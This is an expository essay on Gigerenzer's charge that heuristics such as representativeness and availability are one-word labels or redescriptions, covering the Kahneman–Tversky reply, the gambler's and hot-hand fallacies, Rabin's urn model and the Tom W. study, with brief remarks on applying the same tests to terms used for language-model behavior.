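# One-Word Labels and Redescriptions in Place of Psychological Theory

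## Background: judgment heuristics and what a theory must do

In the debate over psychological theory, a one-word label is a broad noun that researchers use to explain a behavior without specifying any process behind it. A redescription is an explanation that restates what it is meant to explain in other words. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, has argued since the 1980s that much of psychology uses labels and redescriptions in place of theories. His main examples come from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed in the 1970s that people judge probabilities with a few mental shortcuts and gave the shortcuts names such as "representativeness" and "availability". Kahneman and Tversky answered that researchers can measure, test and build on such notions before anyone has a model of them.

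The same doubt applies outside psychology. AI researchers explain the behavior of language models with words such as sycophancy, situational awareness and role-play, and we can ask whether each word explains the behavior or only names it. The older dispute in psychology can teach us how to ask this, because both sides had decades of experiments to argue over.

### The 1974 article

Tversky and Kahneman (1974) gave the heuristics and biases research program its standard statement in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, a short article in *Science*. They argued that people assess the probability of an uncertain event or the value of an uncertain quantity by relying on a small number of heuristics, which are mental shortcuts that replace a hard question with an easier one. They compared this to judging distance by eye. People judge how far away an object is partly by how sharply they see it. This mostly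 works, because distant objects do look blurrier, but in haze it leads people to overestimate distances.

Representativeness is how closely a case resembles a category or process, and the article proposed that people use it to judge probability. In one example, Steve is a shy and tidy man with a passion for detail, and the question is whether he is more likely to be a farmer or a librarian. According to the article, people compare Steve with their stereotype of a librarian, find a close match and report a high probability that he is one.

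Availability is how readily instances come to mind, and people usually use it to judge frequency. A driver who passes an overturned car will think, for a while, that accidents are more likely. Ease of recall is a sensible clue, since people recall examples of common things faster than rare ones. But fame and recency also help recall. When Tversky and Kahneman read out lists of well-known men and women, listeners wrongly judged the sex with the more famous names to be more numerous.

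Anchoring is the habit of starting from an initial value and adjusting it too little. In one experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent in a group that saw 10 and 45 percent in a group that saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Anchoring also affects everyday planning, such as when a new product can reach the market only if every step in a long series succeeds. Planners start from the high chance that any one step succeeds, lower it too little, and end up too confident that the whole plan will succeed.

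### A behavior and its explanation

Farmers far outnumber librarians, and this ought to count in judging which of the two Steve is. An outcome's base rate is how common it is in the population, before one knows anything about the individual case. Resemblance to a stereotype does not depend on the base rate, so we would expect people who judge by resemblance alone to neglect it.

To test this, Kahneman and Tversky gave participants short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some participants learned that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others the reverse. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, fixes how much this should matter:

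odds of engineer = (engineers ÷ lawyers) × (how many times likelier the sketch is for an engineer than for a lawyer)

Suppose a sketch is four times as likely if the person is an engineer. With 70 engineers in the group, the odds that the person is an engineer are 7/3 × 4, or about 9.3 to 1, a probability of 90 percent. With 30 engineers, they are 3/7 × 4, or about 1.7 to 1, a probability of 63 percent. Whatever the sketch, the first odds should be (7/3)², or 5.44, times the second. But the participants gave nearly the same answers in both conditions. For "Dick", a sketch written to be uninformative, they said 50 percent in both. With no sketch, they correctly said 70 and 30 percent. More than twenty years later, in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) summed up the research more mildly, saying that people generally underweight the base rates they are told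 but do not ignore them.

In this experiment, participants' answers barely change when the base rate changes. The proposed explanation is that people judge how similar the sketch is to a stereotype and report that judgment as a probability. Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, accepted this pattern of answers but doubted the explanation. Perhaps participants treated the task like a television show in which a panel guesses a guest's profession. The producers choose the guests deliberately, so base rates don't help the panel.

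These two explanations fit the original answers equally well, but they predict different answers when participants can see for themselves that the draw is random. When Gigerenzer and two colleagues had people pull the sketches blindly out of an urn, the answers moved close to Bayes' rule. Yet Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that the answers for all six informative sketches still missed the Bayesian solution by between 6.6 and 15.5 percent, in the direction that representativeness predicts. Similarity alone therefore doesn't explain why drawing the sketches by hand mattered so much, and distrust of the sampling doesn't explain the remaining errors.

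### What Gigerenzer wants in place of a label

His alternative is the process model, which describes the steps from input to response precisely enough to yield predictions. In *Personal Reflections on Theory and Psychology* (2010), he writes that his own models specify where a person searches for information, when the search stops and how the person then decides.

German students did better on a quiz about the populations of American cities than on one about German cities. Gigerenzer (2024), in *Can psychology learn from the natural sciences?*, explains this by the recognition heuristic, in which people who have heard of only one of two cities choose that one as the larger. Many of the students had heard of Detroit but not Milwaukee, and correctly chose Detroit. They had heard of both Bielefeld and Hanover, so they couldn't use the heuristic for that pair.

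The model makes numerical predictions that would be easy to disprove if they were wrong. Suppose a recognized city is larger than an unrecognized one 80 percent of the time, and a person who recognizes both cities answers correctly 60 percent of the time. Someone who recognizes half of the cities will recognize exactly one name in half of the pairs (80 percent right), neither in a quarter (50 percent, by guessing) and both in a quarter (60 percent). Their overall accuracy will be 0.40 + 0.125 + 0.15, or about 68 percent. Someone who recognizes every city will be right 60 percent of the time. The person who knows less should therefore do better by about eight points, and this advantage should disappear once further knowledge is as good a guide as recognition.

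It is also an easy case, with two options, one clue and a correct answer that can be looked up in an atlas. Much of the disagreement between the two sides was about whether psychologists can get models of this kind for broader judgments, such as what makes one thing seem typical of another.

### The dispute from 1987 to 2024

Gigerenzer cites critics who had already complained in the early 1980s that the heuristics lacked any account of process. His own case begins with Gigerenzer and Murray's *Cognition as Intuitive Statistics* (1987), which argues that psychological theories often come from researchers' tools, and that psychologists who use statistics every day come to picture the mind as an intuitive statistician. The book also contains an early version of the charge of redescription.

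In February 1990 Gigerenzer presented the argument at Stanford, in Tversky's own department. According to Gigerenzer's memoir *The rationality wars* (2024), written 34 years later, Tversky replied in the discussion that he had no theory, only empirical generalizations, and that nobody could therefore refute his ideas. The talk became the 1991 chapter. Most of the chapter is about a separate dispute over which norms of good reasoning psychologists may hold people to, but in some pages near the end Gigerenzer calls the heuristics "largely undefined concepts" that can explain almost anything after the fact.

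Kahneman and Tversky debated Gigerenzer in *Psychological Review* in 1996. They defended their findings at length but answered the complaint about definitions briefly, arguing that experimenters can measure representativeness and so don't need to define it beforehand. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) replied that the heuristics explain too little, because nobody knows when or how they operate, and too much, because one or another of them will fit nearly any result after the fact. He added that a theory can fail by being wrong or by being indeterminate, and that the second may be worse because nobody can disprove or improve an indeterminate theory.

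Two years later he extended his criticism from one research program to the whole field. "Surrogates for Theories" (1998) listed four things that psychologists use in place of a theory: one-word explanations, redescriptions, vague dichotomies and data fitting. The blog post *Theories in Psychology* (2013) quotes the article at length. Gigerenzer describes a one-word explanation there as a noun chosen to relate to the phenomenon and broad enough for researchers to read into it whatever they like. A dichotomy is a pair of opposites, such as nature and nurture, to which researchers assign behavior. He accepted such pairs as a starting point but objected when thinking never got past them.

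Unlike the other substitutes for theory, data fitting involves a real mathematical model. The problem is the model's free parameters, which are numbers that researchers can adjust. If researchers reset them for every new set of results, the model will match almost anything, so a close match is poor evidence that it can predict new results. By contrast, the speed of light in E = mc² is the same in every experiment. Gigerenzer's 2010 essay cites prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles, as a prominent example of the problem.

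The 1998 article attributed psychology's particular problem with this to two habits of the profession. One is null hypothesis testing. In its usual form, the researcher tests the assumption that two groups do not differ, rejects it if the data would be improbable on that assumption, and takes the rejection as support for whatever idea prompted the study. The idea never has to predict anything specific. Gigerenzer recounts a consequence that the psychologist Paul Meehl noticed in 1967. Better measurement makes a physical theory's test harder to pass, because the theory typically predicts a definite value, whereas more data make it easier to confirm a psychological hypothesis that predicts only "some difference."

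The other habit is isolation between the branches of psychology. Each has its own journals, reviewers and grants, and a researcher can make a career in one without reading work from the others. Ideas that might have grown into theories do not spread between branches. Both diagnoses are plausible, though Gigerenzer bases them mainly on his long experience of the field, not on a comparison of branches that test or publish differently.

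Gigerenzer restated the case in 2009 in *Surrogates for Theory*, an essay in the magazine of the Association for Psychological Science. He dropped data fitting from the list and kept three surrogates, all of which account for almost everything afterwards and predict nothing new. His 2024 article changed the list again. It gives three ways of avoiding theory: null hypothesis testing, which he had earlier treated as a cause of the problem; dichotomies; and "as-if" theories, which describe people's choices by a calculation that nobody claims they perform. Data fitting came back under as-if theories, and redescription moved to the preamble. Since the list has changed twice, it would be unwise to treat it as a fixed classification. The 2024 article attributes the shortage of theories to "theory aversion", which itself sounds a good deal like a redescription, although Gigerenzer explains it as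 a conflict between wanting a theory and wanting to avoid the effort and the risk of refutation.

### Four questions to put to an explanatory term

What each side demanded of the other comes down to four questions. Neither side ever drew them up as a list.

1. Do researchers measure the term apart from the behavior it explains? This is Kahneman and Tversky's own standard. If one group of people rates how similar Steve is to a librarian and another group rates how probable it is that he is one, the two ratings could disagree, and their agreement is therefore news. Such a procedure is an operational measure: it gives a concept a value without a theory of what the concept is.
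2. Can one tell from the explanation when the behavior will not occur? Gigerenzer's complaint in 1996 was that nobody had specified which conditions trigger a heuristic and which suppress it.
3. Does the explanation contain steps that an experimenter can alter, with a predicted effect? The recognition heuristic does. Teach people the bare names of the cities they had never heard of, and their scores should fall from 68 percent towards 60.
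4. Does what researchers learn in one task hold in another? Kahneman and Tversky used the same few heuristics for professions, word counts and traffic accidents, which is a strength if availability is the same thing each time. Gigerenzer doubted that it was, and his objection to refitting parameters comes from the same worry.

A term can do well on one of these questions and badly on the rest. Representativeness does much better on the question about measurement than on the one about steps, which is roughly why each side could think it had won.

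Applying these questions to AI requires a few technical terms. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. Post-training is the further training that turns this text predictor into an assistant. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that uses the activations to predict a property, such as whether a sentence in the text is true. In an intervention, researchers change part of the model's internal state, or part of the text, to see whether the behavior changes. With their human participants, Kahneman, Tversky and Gigerenzer could change only the problem, by rewording it or introducing an urn.

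## One-word labels that fit a result and its opposite

Gigerenzer's strongest argument against one-word labels is that researchers can stretch some of them to fit both a result and its opposite, so neither result is evidence that the label explains anything. In his essay for the Association for Psychological Science, he uses an example from gambling and basketball to argue that psychologists stretched "representativeness" in this way.

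### Black after red, a hit after a hit

When a roulette wheel has come up red five times in a row, many people at the table expect black. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely next time, even though the spins are independent. When a basketball player has made five shots in a row, the crowd expects a sixth. Psychologists called this the hot-hand fallacy, because they believed that a player's chance of scoring does not rise after a run of hits. They explained both the expected reversal and the expected continuation by representativeness.

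Tversky and Kahneman argued that people expect even a short stretch of a random sequence to look random. People think that six coin tosses are more likely to come out H-T-H-T-T-H than H-H-H-T-T-T or H-H-H-H-T-H, although each has a probability of 1/64. After a run of red on a roulette wheel, people feel that black is due because a black would make the sequence look more random than another red would. They think chance corrects its own deviations, but later spins only dilute them. If a wheel starts with ten reds and then splits the next 1,000 spins evenly between red and black, red's share falls to 510 out of 1,010, or 50.5 percent, but red is still ten ahead.

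For the player, Gigerenzer says, the resemblance is between the next shot and the run before it, because another hit looks like the earlier hits. With the wheel, people instead compare the whole sequence, including the next spin, with a chance process. If we swapped the two comparisons, we would predict that people expect red from the wheel and a miss from the player. Nobody had specified in advance which comparison goes with which case.

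The psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky, who studied the hot hand in 1985, gave a somewhat better explanation than the one Gigerenzer criticizes. People think random sequences contain fewer long runs than they do, so a player's ordinary runs don't look like chance to them, and they conclude that the player gets hot. On this account, people at a roulette table and at a basketball game both compare the sequence with a mistaken picture of chance, but they respond differently when the two don't match. At the roulette table they still believe the spins are random and expect the other color to come up to balance the run, while at the basketball game they decide that the shots aren't random. The account doesn't explain why a gambler who sees five reds doesn't likewise decide that the wheel is hot.

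### Neglected and overweighted base rates

In Gigerenzer's second pair of opposite results, psychologists use a different label for each. They attribute the neglect of base rates, as in the experiment with the engineers and lawyers, to representativeness. In other experiments, people give the base rate too much weight and the new evidence too little, and psychologists call this conservatism.

Tversky and Kahneman describe a problem in which two thirds of the balls in an urn are one color and one third are another, and someone draws 12 red balls and 8 white ones. If red and white were equally likely to be the majority color at the start, the odds are now 16 to 1 for red, because each red ball doubles the odds, each white one halves them, and there are four more reds than whites. In problems like this, people's estimates are usually far less extreme than the correct ones. Gigerenzer points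 out that one can easily explain this by saying that people anchor on the base rate.

Between them, the labels "representativeness" and "anchoring" fit both answers that are too high and answers that are too low. The earlier sketch is four times as likely to describe an engineer as a lawyer, so in a group with 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, the probability that it describes an engineer is 63 percent. Someone who ignores the base rate will say 80 percent, which is labeled representativeness. Someone who starts from 30 percent and adjusts too little might say 45, which is labeled anchoring.

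I think this pair is less damaging than the wheel and the player, because two processes can reasonably push in opposite directions. One hormone raises blood sugar and another lowers it, so physiologists can use them to explain both high and low readings. But physiologists can measure each hormone separately from the sugar. To use heuristics the same way, psychologists would need to know beforehand which one will have the stronger effect.

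The 1974 article contains evidence against the idea that people anchor when a problem supplies a number to start from. Participants who judged engineers and lawyers largely disregarded a relevant number, while those who watched the wheel of fortune were swayed by an irrelevant one.

### Why fitting either outcome earns no support

By Bayes' rule, a result multiplies the odds of one account over a rival by the ratio of the result's probability under the first account to its probability under the rival.

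Suppose the rival account is that people expect a run to reverse or continue for no particular reason, with a probability of 0.5 for each. Under a label that fits both outcomes equally well, each also has a probability of 0.5. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 whichever outcome occurs, and the result doesn't change the odds between the label and the rival account.

An account that gives reversal a probability of 0.9 can gain support from one result only because it would lose support from the other. If people expect a reversal, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, and the account's chance of being right rises from 50 to 64 percent. If they expect a continuation, the ratio is 0.2 and that chance falls from 50 to 17 percent.

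If a researcher picks the resemblance after seeing the result but was equally likely to pick either one, the probability of the result is still only 0.5. The result looks certain given the resemblance the researcher picked, but it would have been impossible given the other, so its probability was 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The same is true when AI researchers attribute opposite changes in a model's behavior to its awareness of being tested.

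The two fallacies support representativeness over the view that people understand independent events perfectly well. Suppose that under this view there is an 80 percent chance that people expect neither reversal nor continuation and a 10 percent chance of each error, while under representativeness each error has a 45 percent chance. Then either error favors representativeness by 4.5 to 1. The fallacies are good evidence that people misunderstand random sequences in some way, but not that representativeness explains the misunderstanding.

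Gigerenzer's stronger conclusion that "no theory should predict both a phenomenon and its contrary" can't be right as it stands. The theory of gravity explains both why a stone falls and why a helium balloon rises, because the object's density compared with the air's determines which to expect. Representativeness needed a condition of this kind. An account that gave a probability of 0.9 to reversal for wheels and 0.9 to continuation for players would gain a factor of 1.8 from each success, or 3.24 from both.

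### When people expect a reversal

Peter Ayton and Ilan Fischer looked for such a condition in two experiments published in 2004. In one, 32 students in London played 200 rounds of a computer roulette game with two equally likely colors. Before each spin, they predicted the color and rated their confidence. They won five pence for a correct prediction and lost five pence otherwise.

The longer a color's run had been, the less likely the students were to predict that color again. But their confidence rose with each consecutive successful prediction, at least up to four, and generally fell with each failure. The same students expected the colors to reverse and their own success to continue, even though the sequence of colors and the sequence of wins and losses had the same statistical properties. Each was a series of independent events with a probability of one half.

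In this experiment the students chose a color but rated their confidence on a scale, so perhaps the difference came from the two kinds of response. The other experiment used only one kind. Students in Israel judged which of two sources had produced each of several strings of 21 symbols: a basketball player or a coin, a soccer team or a roulette wheel, a tennis player's serve or a die. They tended to attribute the streaky strings to the athletes and the strings with many alternations to the coin, wheel or die.

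Ayton and Fischer think people learn the two expectations separately. Human performance really is streaky in some activities, such as golf putting and bowling. Many natural sequences, however, work like drawing cards from a deck without putting them back, so each outcome makes another of the same kind less likely. In an example Ayton and Fischer borrow from the psychologist Steven Pinker, the more railroad cars have gone by, the sooner one should expect the caboose. On their account, people see a sequence, decide what sort of process it resembles, and expect what that process usually does. Ayton and Fischer concede that this is still representativeness "in some very general sense", but their version adds that what people expect depends on the process they have in mind, and that claim could have turned out to be wrong.

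Other researchers divided the cases somewhat differently. In Burns and Corpus (2004), *Randomness and inductions from streaks*, people expected streaks to continue in scenarios they considered nonrandom and to reverse in scenarios they considered random, a distinction that need not match the one between human and inanimate. Fischer and Savranevski (2015), in *Extending the two faces of subjective randomness*, asked people to describe what might have produced various sequences and found two categories besides chance mechanisms and human performance.

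A coin-tossing experiment by Eric Gold and Gordon Hester, described in detail in Rabin's *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers* (2000), is harder to fit into any of these categories. Students heard the results of 22 flips of a coin painted red and black. The last four flips were red. The students then chose between 70 points for certain and a bet that paid 100 points. Some would win the bet if the next flip was red, others if it was black. Of those who needed red, 24 out of 29 took the certain points, compared with 8 out of 30 of those who needed black, so most students evidently thought that black was due.

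Other students took a 24-minute break, then reviewed the earlier results before the same flip. Of these students, 18 of the 32 who needed red took the certain points, as did 13 of the 29 who needed black. The gap between the groups fell from 56 percentage points to 11. The coin was still an inanimate object, and the sequence looked just as unlike chance as before. Apparently people thought a coin that had rested was less obliged to make up for its reds. Neither the original label nor a rule about humans and objects would predict this.

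### Deriving both beliefs from one assumption

In a paper published in 2002, the economist Matthew Rabin proposed a model in which the gambler's fallacy leads to a belief very like the hot hand. The model starts from what Tversky and Kahneman called the law of small numbers, the idea that people exaggerate how closely a small sample resembles the population it comes from. Rabin made this precise by assuming that a person reasons correctly by Bayes' rule but believes that outcomes are drawn from an urn without replacement, when they are really independent.

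Suppose a person imagines a roulette wheel as an urn of ten balls, five red and five black. After three reds, two of the seven remaining balls are red, so the person puts the chance of another red at 2/7, or 29 percent. The true chance is still 50 percent, and underestimating it after a run of reds is called the gambler's fallacy.

Now suppose the person is watching a basketball player and doesn't know how good the player is today. On an average day the urn holds five hits and five misses, and on a hot day it holds eight hits and two misses. The person starts out with odds of 9 to 1 that the day is average. Then the player makes four shots in a row. Without replacement, the probability of this is

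- average urn: 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 × 2/7 = 1/42, or about 0.024
- hot urn: 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 = 1/3

The run is therefore 14 times as likely from the hot urn. The odds that the player is hot rise from 1:9 to 14:9, a probability of 0.61. If shots were independent, the probability of four hits would be 0.5⁴ for an average player and 0.8⁴ for a hot one. The run would then be only about 6.6 times as likely from a hot player, and the probability that the player is hot would be 0.42. Someone who believes in the urn thinks an average player is bound to miss soon, so they take a run of hits as strong evidence that the player isn't average. The same mistake leads people to expect black at the roulette table and to believe too quickly that a player is hot.

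What they expect from the next shot depends on whether they think the urn is about to be refilled. The table shows the probabilities for runs of different lengths, assuming the urn was not refilled during the run.

| Hits in a row | Player is hot | Next shot is a hit, after a refill | Next shot is a hit, no refill | Next shot is a hit, refill 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
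| 1 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Someone who is unsure about the refill expects a slight reversal after one or two hits and a continuation after four or five. With independent shots, the correct probability of another hit after four hits would be 0.63. So someone certain of a refill overestimates that probability, and someone certain that there has been no refill underestimates it.

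The refill and the size of the urn are numbers that a researcher can estimate in one task and use in another. A researcher who instead chose the refill afresh for every experiment could get either result, but that would be the data fitting Gigerenzer objects to. Rabin stresses that the strength of the gambler's fallacy determines how much people overinterpret short runs, which makes the model easy to refute. He also suspected that its simple form would not fit the size of both effects at once.

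Rabin's paper only sketches how a belief in hot hands would develop. Rabin and Vayanos (2010), in *The Gambler's and Hot-Hand Fallacies*, work it out. Their example is an investor watching a mutual fund, whose returns depend on the ability of its managers and on luck. The investor believes that luck tends to reverse:

luck now = fresh luck − α × (last period's luck + δ × the luck before that + δ² × the luck before that, and so on)

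Here α is the strength of the expected reversal and δ is how slowly it fades. Rabin and Vayanos estimated α at about 0.2 and δ at about 0.7 from an experiment in which people tried to make up random coin tosses. After three heads in a row, the participants wrote down a fourth only 30 percent of the time.

Suppose that the managers are all equally good, so that the returns are independent. The investor's expectations then depend on their prior beliefs about the managers. An investor who is certain that ability never changes expects reversals, as they would when watching a fair coin. An investor who knows that managers usually stay for more than one period, but thinks they may differ in ability, expects short streaks to reverse and long ones to continue. When a streak doesn't reverse, this investor concludes that better or worse managers must have joined the fund.

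An investor who rules nothing out about how long managers stay will eventually decide that they change every period, so that nobody's luck has time to even out. This false belief leads the investor to predict the returns correctly, and so to do better than an investor who knows something true about how long managers stay.

The label lacked this kind of condition. People should expect a streak to continue when they think that some underlying state, such as a player's form, may change and then last for a while, but not when they are watching a coin that everyone knows to be fair. The model also predicts, less obviously, that the expectation of a reversal can grow over the first few outcomes of a streak before it shrinks, as it does in the "no refill" column of the table. Rabin and Vayanos report that a 2008 experiment by Elena Asparouhova and two colleagues found this pattern. The model, which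 has one assumption, did better here than a rival by three financial economists that uses two labels, conservatism to justify the reversals and representativeness to justify the streaks. The rival model predicts that the expectation of a reversal shrinks from the start.

A 1961 experiment by Ward Edwards also fits. He had 120 air force trainees predict a series of 1,000 left and right signals. They tended to expect reversals in the first 200 trials and continuations in the last 600, as if they had noticed that the reversals weren't coming and had begun to believe in streaks. Rabin warns that the result is hard to interpret because the trainees didn't know how the signals were generated.

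Ayton and Fischer's roulette players fit the model less well. Their confidence rose over runs of only one to four wins, but under the model we would expect some fear of a reversal first. This favors Ayton and Fischer's own view that people learn the two expectations separately, although a confidence rating isn't quite a probability. In *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, Rao and Hastie (2023) reviewed the competing accounts and preferred Rabin's.

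Gigerenzer was right that nobody could have predicted from the word "representativeness" alone that people would expect black from the wheel and a hit from the player. But he was too pessimistic about the idea behind the word. In 2010, twenty-five years after the basketball study, Rabin and Vayanos turned an assumption from Tversky and Kahneman's work on small samples into a model that predicts when each belief will appear.

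### Is the hot hand a fallacy?

All of these explanations assume that players don't get hot, or do so much less than people think. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky compared how often players scored after a run of hits and after a run of misses, and found no sign of a hot hand. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Gambler's and Hot Hand Fallacies*, showed that this comparison is biased.

The bias already appears with three tosses of a fair coin. Each of the eight possible sequences can be scored by the proportion of tosses following a head that are also heads. TTH and TTT have no score because no toss follows a head. The other six score 1 for HHH, ½ for HHT, 0 for HTH, 0 for HTT, 1 for THH and 0 for THT. Their average is 5/12, or about 42 percent, even though the chance of heads is 50 percent on every toss, whatever came before. The average is too low because it weights every sequence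 equally, however many tosses follow a head. HHH has two heads that follow a head, but it counts no more than HTT, which has only one tail that follows a head.

A player without a hot hand should therefore appear to do slightly worse after a run of hits, so appearing to do equally well is evidence of a hot hand. Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the bias, which reversed the conclusions of several prominent studies.

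So part of what representativeness was supposed to explain may have been a correct belief, but not all of it was. *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, accepts two other findings of the 1985 study: fans think the effect is much larger than it is, and people see hot hands even in completely random sequences. The post's guess is that fans exaggerate because people tend to overrate any effect once they start paying attention to it. This may have something to do with availability, another word psychologists have used in several senses.

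## Kahneman and Tversky's reply that a quantity can be measured before it is defined

Rabin and Vayanos needed a mathematical model to say when people expect a streak to end. In their 1996 reply to Gigerenzer, Kahneman and Tversky argued that psychologists can test an idea without such a model. They wrote that representativeness "need not be defined a priori", because experimenters can ask people how closely a case resembles a category.

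Kahneman and Tversky compared representativeness to loudness, fairness and confidence, which psychologists also measure by asking for ratings. Participants rely on their own understanding of the words, and the experimenter doesn't need a theory. Suppose a researcher suspects that people judge a car's speed by how loud it is. One group could rate the loudness of passing cars while another estimates their speeds. If the loudest cars get the highest estimates even when they are the slowest, the researcher has learned something about how people judge speed, without knowing how the ear works.

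### Tom W.

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, had already used this design with a fictitious graduate student called Tom W. According to a short sketch, Tom is intelligent but not truly creative, likes order, writes rather dully apart from some corny puns and flashes of science fiction, and has little sympathy for other people. Three groups answered different questions about the same nine fields of graduate study:

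- The base-rate group, 69 people who had not read about Tom, estimated what percentage of first-year graduate students in the United States were in each field.
- The similarity group, 65 people, read the sketch and ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to the typical student in each.
- The prediction group, 114 graduate students in psychology, read the sketch and ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying each one.

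The prediction group also learned that a psychologist had written the sketch when Tom was in high school, from projective tests, in which people respond to ambiguous material such as inkblots. The table gives each group's average rankings, where 1 is the most similar or most likely field.

| Field | Estimated share of students | Similarity rank | Likelihood rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
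| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Business administration | 15% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Physical and life sciences | 12% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Law | 9% | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 8% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation of −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises. Judged likelihood had a correlation of 0.97 with similarity and −0.65 with estimated base rate.

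Kahneman (2002) explains in his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, that he and Tversky wrote the sketch to resemble students in the less popular fields. Anyone who ranked the fields by similarity would therefore tend to put the small ones first, while a ranking by base rate would put them last. So the negative figure doesn't mean that the students thought small fields were likelier because they were small.

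When Kahneman and Tversky asked the students how often predictions from projective tests would pick the right field, the median answer was 23 percent. By the estimates in the table, someone who always guessed humanities and education would be right 20 percent of the time, so the students apparently thought the tests behind the sketch added very little. Yet more than 95 percent of them ranked computer science above humanities and education, which had almost three times as many students.

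Gigerenzer had dismissed this result in 1991 because the students had no reason to think that anyone had picked Tom at random. But the 1973 paper also describes a study of five ninth-grade boys in which the instructions did mention random selection. For each boy, the correlation between likelihood and similarity was between 0.88 and 0.96, while the correlation between likelihood and base rate ranged from −0.35 to 0.62. Some participants read that people like them got 55 percent of such predictions right, and others read 27 percent. The lower figure made participants less confident, but their rankings were hardly any closer to the base rates. Participants also ranked the fields for "Don", about whom they learned nothing, and these rankings had a correlation of 0.74 with the base rates. So they knew roughly how common the fields were, and used this when they had no other information.

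All of this is based on six sketches and one list of fields. In *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions*, Chan and Feldman (2024) planned to use 800 participants to repeat all seven studies in the 1973 paper. They told reviewers in *Reply to PCIRR decision letter reviews #609* that they knew of no earlier replication of the whole set.

Much of the exchange was about a separate question, whether the students made an error. Gigerenzer argued that Kahneman and Tversky held people to norms that were too narrow. Frequentists define probability as how often something happens in the long run, so to them the probability that one particular person studies law is meaningless. Kahneman and Tversky called this position "normative agnosticism" and replied that someone who gives a probability of 99 percent both to an event and to its opposite has surely made a mistake. Vranas (2000), in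 *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, found that the two sides had partly talked past each other. Gigerenzer didn't deny that there are norms for single cases, but complained that his opponents took them for granted. Vranas defended the norms, partly by arguing that someone whose degrees of confidence break the laws of probability can be led into bets that lose money whatever happens. The correlation of 0.97 doesn't depend on who is right, because people can rank fields by similarity whether or not they should.

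### What the correlation leaves open

An explanation is circular if the only evidence for the cause is the effect it is supposed to explain. The Tom W. study had separate evidence, from 65 people who were not asked about probability. If the students had followed the base rates, the correlation between likelihood and similarity would have been negative and the hypothesis would have failed. People must also have largely agreed on how to rank the fields, because the average ranks run from about 2 to 8. If their rankings had been very different, all the averages would have been close to 5. Gigerenzer's 1996 rejoinder doesn't discuss these correlations, and Kahneman was surprised that his critics had passed over them.

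The method is harder to apply to the roulette wheel and the basketball player than to Tom W., where there was only one obvious comparison to make. A researcher can ask people which of two sequences looks more like the work of a fair coin, as Kahneman and Tversky suggest. But for the player, the researcher would have to measure both resemblance to the run so far and resemblance to chance, and only an experiment could show which one predicts people's expectations.

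The similarity group and the prediction group may also have given the same ranking because they were answering nearly the same question. Perhaps the students took "likely" to mean something like "fitting". Gigerenzer points out, in discussing another problem, that the dictionary meanings of "probable" include "plausible" and "having an appearance of truth". Kahneman considers this possibility and thinks it highly unlikely that educated people's concept of probability coincides with similarity. The answers about Don support him, since people who were asked the same question about likelihood in that case used the base rates.

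Still, a high correlation doesn't settle the matter by itself. In a study by Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler, participants judged the home team's chance of winning each of 20 basketball games and later rated the strength of the teams. The correlation between the two was 0.99, higher than for Tom W. But Kahneman grants that people could reasonably take a question about who will win as a question about which team is stronger.

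Both rankings might also come from a third judgment. Kahneman reasons this way about a study of 37 public causes. Rankings of the causes by importance, by the size of the donation people would make, by political support and by moral satisfaction were all very similar, and he concludes that people based all four on the same emotional reaction. In the case of Tom W., the third judgment might be how common people like him are in each field, which Bayes' rule requires along with the base rate. Someone who estimated this and then forgot about the base rate could produce the same ranking as someone who compared Tom with a stereotype.

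Kahneman and Tversky were right that measurement can come before theory. People used thermometers long before physicists explained heat as the motion of molecules. Mercury and alcohol thermometers give similar readings, which is a reason to believe that they measure the same thing. But Kahneman and Tversky applied "representativeness" to people, coins and the world economy, and nobody in the exchange showed that ratings of Tom W. and ratings of coin tosses measure the same quantity. Gigerenzer accepted that researchers can start with numerical ratings, but added that they eventually have to describe more precisely what they are measuring.

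### Gestalt principles and premature models

We also can't predict from the rankings when people will rely on resemblance. Kahneman and Tversky admitted that they had no comprehensive account of which tasks evoke which heuristics, although they had found some of the conditions. For example, people use base rates more when a problem concerns a repeated event, or when they can see the base rate as the result of a cause. In a postscript to their reply, they argued that much good psychology would fail if it had to specify such conditions fully.

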